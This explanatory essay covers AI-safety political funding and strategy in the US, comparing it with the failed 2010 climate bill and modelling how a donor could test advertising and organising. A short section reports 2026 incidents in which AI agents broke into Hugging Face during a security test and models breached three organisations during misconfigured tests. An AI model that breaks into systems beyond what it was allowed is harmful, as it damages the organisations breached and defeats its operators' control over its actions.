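The biggest known donors on both sides have a financial stake in AI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, is linked to another $100 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in June. The firm's founders contributed $116 million in the whole election and the Brockmans $50 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. These totals include gifts to other groups, so not all of the money was meant to influence AI rules.

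Less is known about who funds Public First, because Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), which does not have to name its donors. NDTV Profit names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, as a funder but gives no amount. Scripps News reports that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic, which implies that the company gave about $20 million more after its February gift.

Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic did not allow its first $20 million to be used to influence federal elections. Many news organisations had assumed the opposite. Public First's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending by then, so the belief that Anthropic was funding them may have made them look more powerful than they were.

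The restricted money may have helped the electoral work anyway. Lawyers usually take the tax rules to mean that a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half its money on supporting or opposing candidates. If Public First Action spent $20 million on public education, it could spend almost another $20 million on elections, provided other donors supplied it. (The actual limit may be lower, as Transformer notes.)

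Donors with AI shares may soon have much more to give, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public. But those shares could lose value just when a campaign needs money, much as donations to the Alliance fell after the financial crisis. Opponents can also say that Anthropic's backers want rules that would hurt its competitors. This is not a strong argument, because the rules would apply to Anthropic too, though a company that already tests its models carefully would have fewer new costs.

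Pressure from within the industry has also affected donors. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected strongly following the Bores race. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again.

### Companies that endorse rules and fund their opponents

OpenAI's position resembles that of the USCAP companies that belonged to trade groups fighting the climate bill. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that developers needed to "pace the frontier," the news agency ANI reported. But OpenAI had lobbied hard against state AI safety rules. Its president was one of the largest donors to the network that wanted light regulation, and OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped conceive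 that network.

OpenAI says the political groups are independent of it. A company can also consistently want a national law while opposing fifty different state laws, so the test of OpenAI's position is what it will accept in a national law. USCAP at least published a detailed blueprint, so outsiders could see what its members had agreed to.

Anthropic is harder to compare with anything in the climate fight, because it sells a leading AI product while supporting the state laws that much of its industry opposes. Unlike the companies in USCAP, two of the leading AI companies are linked to opposing political networks. Legislators can therefore point to a company when others say that strict rules are unworkable, but the industry cannot promise them a deal.

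### The break-ins by AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, caused several public incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

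These incidents probably made the danger easier to imagine, but polls show little sign of a sudden change in opinion. In February, *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan 2026) described a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The 64 percent in AP-NORC's September poll is only slightly higher, and that poll asked all adults about AI's development rather than voters about its use.

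Another pair of polls shows a larger rise. In an NBC News poll from late February and early March, 57 percent of registered voters said AI's costs outweighed its benefits, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But the questions were again worded differently, and midterm voters differ from registered voters as a whole.

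Gallup's monthly question is the only one of these that stayed the same throughout. The share who named technology as the top problem was below half a percent from May to July and 1 percent in August and September. It had also been 1 percent in April, before the incidents, so the small rise may mean nothing.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also repeated its questions in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second round can serve only as another baseline because it ended on 19 July, before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

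The longer trend suggests that neither the incidents nor the political advertising caused most of the concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, before Leading the Future existed. Unlike Gore's campaign, groups that warn about AI have seen public opinion move their way without having to pay for it.

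People were most worried about the kind of harm that had just been in the news. In the October ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell how much of the 73 percent was due to the break-ins.

### Which likenesses hold

The two fights are most alike in the Senate. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election. Democrats won back both chambers in November, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60. Climate legislation passed in 2022 through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, but that process would be poorly suited to AI regulation because a requirement to test AI models has little to do with federal spending or revenue.

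AI risk campaigns face a less sympathetic president than the climate campaign did in 2009. Obama wanted a climate bill, while Trump opposes slowing AI development and can veto a law he dislikes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. The 2026 midterms also did not clearly give Democrats a mandate on AI. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes their victory mainly to inflation and dissatisfaction with Trump, and more than half of voters called government corruption crucial to their vote.

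The other strong similarity is that voters give both issues low priority. A senator can see that most people distrust AI and still expect them to vote on the cost of living, just as senators in 2010 could ignore polls favouring carbon limits. The data centre votes are the best evidence that this could change, though so far they have produced more pressure over local costs and the environment than over dangerous AI models.

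The comparison is weakest as a reason for advocates to persuade the country first, because most Americans, including about half of Republicans, already think AI is moving too fast. Advocates also have state laws to defend while they wait for a more favourable president.

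## What each explanation would have a donor to AI risk campaigns do

How a donor should spend money on AI policy depends partly on which explanation of the 2010 defeat is right. Since the evidence doesn't settle that, it also matters how much a donor would lose by following each piece of advice if the explanation behind it is wrong.

### Bank the money before announcing it

If Gore's side lost for lack of money, donors should give more. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, estimates that climate philanthropy came to $9-15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024, which implies $450-750 million for AI. But a bigger budget may not be enough. Skocpol thinks Nisbet overstated the environmentalists' resources, yet she agrees that the campaign for cap and trade was probably better funded than the campaign for any earlier environmental bill. She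 considers how they used the money a more relevant question.

The more useful advice is to publicise money only once the campaign holds it, because the coal coalition pointed to Gore's $100 million a year to raise money from its own members. A large public target can also attract other donors, but showing them the plan in private would keep most of that benefit.

A campaign also needs to know that next year's money will arrive, because it can't build local groups if it may have to lay off their organisers. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) expects billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety work. Suppose a donor pledges shares worth $30 million and plans to sell a third each year. If the price halves after the first sale, the campaign gets $20 million. Selling all the shares at the start would avoid this, though the campaign would miss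 any later rise in price.

*We need unhobbled donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who works in AI safety communications, urges individual donors to give quickly, before larger sums arrive. Donors can give quickly and still support a campaign for several years if they provide the whole sum at the start.

### Test the advertising on a comparison group

If the advertising was too weak, the first purchase should be a test with a holdout group. A common rule gives the number of people to interview in each group:

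n = 16p(1−p)/d²

Here p is the share of people who give the answer the campaign wants, and d is the smallest change worth detecting. If half already give that answer, p is 0.5 and the top of the fraction is 4. Detecting a change of two percentage points (d = 0.02) then takes 10,000 people per group, or 20,000 in all. Detecting a one-point change takes 40,000 per group, because halving d quadruples n.

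The 16 comes from requiring the test to find an effect only 5 percent of the time if the advertisements do nothing, and 80 percent of the time if they have an effect of size d. Meeting both requirements means d must be 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups varies by chance. The square of the standard error is 2p(1−p)/n, so n is 2 × 2.8² × p(1−p)/d², and 2 × 2.8² is 15.7, which rounds to 16.

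The rule has some awkward consequences for a campaign:

- Finding out which of two messengers works better takes far more people than finding out whether either works at all. If one moves opinion by two points and the other by three, the difference is one point, and the donor needs 40,000 people per group.
- If only half of the people in the advertising group notice the advertisements, a two-point effect on those who do becomes one point across the group. That also takes 40,000.
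- To learn the effect on Republicans, the donor has to interview 10,000 Republicans per group. Ten thousand people who happen to include some Republicans won't do.

Salience is more useful for advertisers to test than agreement, and it can be cheaper to measure. Only about 1 percent of Americans name technology as the country's biggest problem, and detecting a rise to 2 percent takes roughly 2,400 people per group.

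Television makes the test much harder if the donor assigns whole media markets, because people in the same market resemble each other. The donor then has to multiply n by 1 + (m−1)r, where m is the number of interviews per market and r measures the resemblance. Even if r is only 0.01, 200 interviews per market would raise n from 10,000 to about 30,000, or 150 markets per group, and the United States has only 210 markets in total. With unlimited interviews, the donor would still need about 100 markets per group. Surveying opinion beforehand and measuring the change would help, but assigning postcodes or households is usually better.

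Skocpol would object to some of this. She thinks environmental groups spent far too much on polling, and she calls paying psychologists to find appealing phrases an even bigger waste, because it reveals nothing about the networks and organisations that move Congress. This is a good objection to testing slogans, but a weaker one to using holdout groups, which can also show whether organising works.

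### Choose messengers who can afford to stay

If messengers were the problem, a donor should ask what would happen to each potential spokesperson if their own party turned against the cause. A retired general or a pastor doesn't have to win a primary, and a senator who has just won re-election has nearly six years before the next one. A Republican with presidential ambitions is a much riskier choice, however famous. Newt Gingrich spent one day filming for the Alliance and later called it a mistake.

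The first lesson for AI safety in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* is to form alliances with people in both parties. The article suggests that Gore might have made his 2006 film less divisive by working with a prominent Republican such as Arnold Schwarzenegger or John McCain. That may be so, but McCain abandoned the climate bill when he faced a primary challenge. The article's advice to build relationships with congressional aides and think tank analysts on both sides is easier to follow, because aides and analysts do not have to face primary voters.

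*Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, found that donors gave left-leaning climate groups at least ten times as much money as right-of-centre ones. When funders did approach conservatives, they usually tried to win them over to policies the left had already designed. A donor who wants Republican messengers for AI rules should therefore let Republicans help write the rules.

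Campos and Schiff warn in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that close ties between AI safety funders and AI companies could make organisations reluctant to support work the companies would consider hostile. They also warn against relying on a few rich donors, citing the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been one of the field's major funders.

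A campaign should disclose who paid for it, whether those funders own shares in AI companies, and whether any company can veto its work. Disclosure can reduce its influence. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* says that senior Trump administration officials watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can link to the main funders. But if officials are already tracing the money, hiding its source would gain the campaign little and risk a scandal.

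### Fund constituents around a named bill

If Gore's campaign failed for lack of organising, the donor should pay local groups to bring constituents to meet their undecided legislators and ask them to vote for a particular bill. Most of this counts as lobbying, so the donor should give through a 501(c)(4). Skocpol also advises funders to support several coalitions with different strategies, whereas Gore wanted one large campaign.

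Organisers can draw on plenty of local anger, but a 2025 Waging Nonviolence article by the research group Social Change Lab describes resistance to AI as scattered and focused on specific harms. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report for the group, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate activists could use very different tactics because they agreed on one goal, to limit warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence have no such shared goal. Agreeing on a bill would give them one, at least for a while.

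Choosing the bill is harder for AI than it was for climate. Leicht argues that the rules worth having will change as the technology does. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would be making an unworkable demand today. Supporters who joined for one demand may also see a new one as a betrayal. He would rather fund narrow groups with their own causes, such as unions, artists, or the youth organisation Encode, which has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

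His objection is strongest against slogans that contain technical thresholds. A bill that requires outside testing and lets an agency update the tests would go out of date more slowly, and organisers could explain it in a sentence.

Losing with a bad bill can also do damage. AI Impacts cites President Clinton's proposed energy tax of 1993, which had exemptions for favoured industries, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a climate treaty whose terms the Senate had already rejected. Both defeats helped opponents rally against environmentalists. A commenter on the forum post *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* had advised AI safety groups to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties, and thought the groups had made a mistake by ignoring this advice. The test is easy to apply, and a bill that fails it is unlikely to get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate.

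Campaigns can also target companies. Campos and Schiff describe how Henry Spira, an American animal welfare campaigner, used advertisements and demonstrations to threaten companies' reputations while holding frequent talks with their employees. Several companies made the changes he demanded. AI also depends on a few companies, and pressing one of them doesn't require 60 votes in the Senate. But a company can break a voluntary promise much more easily than it can ignore a law.

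### Where the advice conflicts

The donor can't follow all of this advice at once, because organisers need years of secure funding, while an experiment is pointless unless the donor is willing to stop funding what fails. The donor could commit to the issue for three years but to any particular method for only one.

A donor who waits nine months for test results before hiring anyone would start organising too late, as the Alliance did, so the donor should delay only the advertising until the results are in.

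A donor who presses undecided legislators will struggle to learn whether the pressure works, because there are so few of them. Suppose there are 20 undecided senators and the donor randomly leaves ten of them alone. If five of the ten under pressure vote for the bill, compared with two of the others, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. The donor would have given up ten possible votes for an experiment that would show very little. Experimenting with towns inside each state would be better.

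Skocpol and AI Impacts also disagree about whom to organise. Skocpol concluded that climate reformers needed a popular movement on the centre left, while AI Impacts wants AI safety to stay nonpartisan and avoid taking positions on unrelated issues. AI Impacts' advice is better suited to passing a federal bill because of the Senate's rules, but Skocpol's approach could be enough in a state with a large Democratic majority.

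### How to spend $30 million over three years

Suppose a donor has $30 million in cash to support a federal bill requiring outside tests of powerful AI models, and picks ten states with undecided senators. The costs below are invented but plausible.

| When | What the money buys | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–9 | A test of the advertising | $2 million |
| Months 1–12 | 15 organisers and grants to local groups | $3 million |
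| Months 13–36 | 40 organisers and the same groups, working on the bill | $10 million |
| Months 13–36 | Advertising, if the test succeeds | $8 million |
| Any time | A reserve for a vote or a crisis | $5 million |
| Throughout | Legal advice, disclosure and surveys | $2 million |

To test its advertisements, the campaign recruits 30,000 voters, expecting a third to drop out, and shows the advertisements online and on streaming services to a randomly chosen half. It interviews everyone at the start, after a month, and again three months later. At $20 each, about 70,000 interviews cost $1.4 million, leaving $600,000 to make and show the advertisements.

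The main question is whether AI is very important to people's vote, and about half say yes at the start. Saying yes is easy, so the campaign also offers everyone a link for writing to their senators and counts how many people use it.

The donor should set the stopping rule before seeing the results. The campaign should continue if the measured rise is at least 1.4 points, which is about the margin of error with 10,000 people in each group, and if clearly more people in the advertising group write to their senators. Requiring a measured rise of two points, the effect the test is designed to detect, would be too strict. If the true effect is exactly two points, chance will push the measured result below two about half the time, and the donor will cancel a campaign that works.

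The third interview helps to set a price for each additional concerned voter. If showing someone the advertisements about 20 times costs $1 and the effect is two points, each additional concerned voter costs $50. If only one point remains after three months, each one costs $100. The donor could decide beforehand to pay no more than that, though the margin of error makes this a rough estimate.

At $50 each, $8 million would add 160,000 concerned voters, or 16,000 in each of the ten states. A senator might never notice them unless someone brought them to a meeting, so the plan has good reason to give more to organisers than to advertising even if the test succeeds. If the test fails, the plan splits the $8 million equally between the local groups and the reserve.

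To test organising, the campaign lists 40 towns in each state, with about 5,000 adults each, and randomly picks 20 where organisers will work in the first year. Across all the states, 200 towns have organisers and 200 don't. A year later, the campaign asks residents in all 400 towns whether they have contacted a member of Congress about AI. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent requires about 14 interviews per town, or 5,600 in all, even allowing for neighbours' tendency to give similar answers. Using many small towns avoids the problem that makes it so expensive to run the test across media markets.

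A one-point rise means 50 more people in each town. Each organiser would cover about 13 towns and have to find roughly 670 people in a year, which is ambitious but possible with help from existing local groups.

**Other stopping rules.** The campaign signs contracts with the local groups, as HCAN planned to do in each state, and replaces any group that misses its commitments for two quarters in a row. If the bill has no sponsors from both parties by month 18, the organisers switch to defending state laws. The donor also reviews the bill once a year with technical experts, in case Leicht is right and it has become obsolete.

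Neither test can show whether a campaign changes senators' votes, because there are too few senators. The donor will have to judge that, partly from what senators' staff say about why the senators changed their positions.

### Is one defeat enough to learn from?

AI Impacts warns against learning too much from a single case. The We campaign is especially hard to learn from because it involves one bill, one result and at least four explanations, so almost any adviser can find support in it. A commenter in *Climate change issue worked out with polarization involved*, a forum discussion, objects that such comparisons explain an international problem entirely through American politics. If a treaty or European law turns out to matter most for AI, it may be a mistake to focus on how to win sixty votes in the Senate.

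Climate and AI differ in ways that could matter more than any campaign's tactics. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), a climate campaigner's essay for people in AI safety, points out that billions of people emit carbon while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. That should make AI easier to regulate. But people claim AI will cure cancer, which nobody claimed about fossil fuels, so the case for restraint is harder to make.

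These objections should change how confidently a donor follows each piece of advice. Keeping quiet about a budget, disclosing funders and testing advertisements cost little and would be sensible even if Gore had never run a campaign. Putting $13 million into organisers is a much larger bet on Skocpol's reading of one episode, so the donor in the example tests organising in the first year.

### Is there already enough concern?

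Voters already dislike AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which they had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Leicht thinks more campaigning could waste this advantage. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he credits this partly to opposition that looked grassroots. If a rich donor had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake.

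This is a strong argument against paying to make Americans generally more worried. It is a weaker argument against organising people who are already worried, though it gives donors another reason to work through existing local groups and be open about who pays them. Concern can also fall, as concern about climate did between 2008 and 2010, so advertising that only prevents a fall has some value.

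If a campaign does advertise, it might do better to address worries people already have. The climate essay says its author's movement relied too much on facts and fear, which often left people feeling helpless. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people were worried about losing jobs to AI and 27 percent about AI systems going rogue, the least common concern. But a campaign about jobs may win a law that protects jobs rather than one that addresses rogue AI. The essay also warns against presenting one threshold as the point where disaster begins, as climate campaigners did with 1.5°C of warming. A campaign that names the year when AI will become uncontrollable could lose its credibility if that year passes without it happening.

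Some funders doubt that public campaigns matter much. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a grantmaker credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and says public argument may be necessary but is far from sufficient. But Transformer notes that some insider successes have been fragile. Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, for instance, lasted only until Trump took office.

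### Preparing for a later opening

A campaign that fails to pass a law now might still make one possible later. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that advocates should first make a pause in AI development politically thinkable, even if they end up choosing another policy. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends patiently building organisations and relationships that can act when an opportunity arises. Congress passed a climate law twelve years after the Senate gave up on cap and trade.

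Advertising is a poor way to prepare for an opening that far off, because its effects usually fade. If a two-point effect halved every six months, only 0.03 points would remain after three years. That rate is a guess, but even a much slower one would leave little after twelve years. An organisation with members, or a carefully drafted bill, can last much longer.

Openings can also close quickly. Ackva and colleagues think climate funders mistook the unusual attention of 2018 to 2022 for deep and permanent support. By the 2024 election, neither major presidential candidate was campaigning much on climate.

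A crisis does not create an opening by itself. The climate essay uses the writer Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. Its author thinks that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, there were plenty of policy proposals but no broad movement to press for them. The $5 million reserve in the example is for a crisis like that, but it would be of little use without the local groups the donor began funding in the first month.
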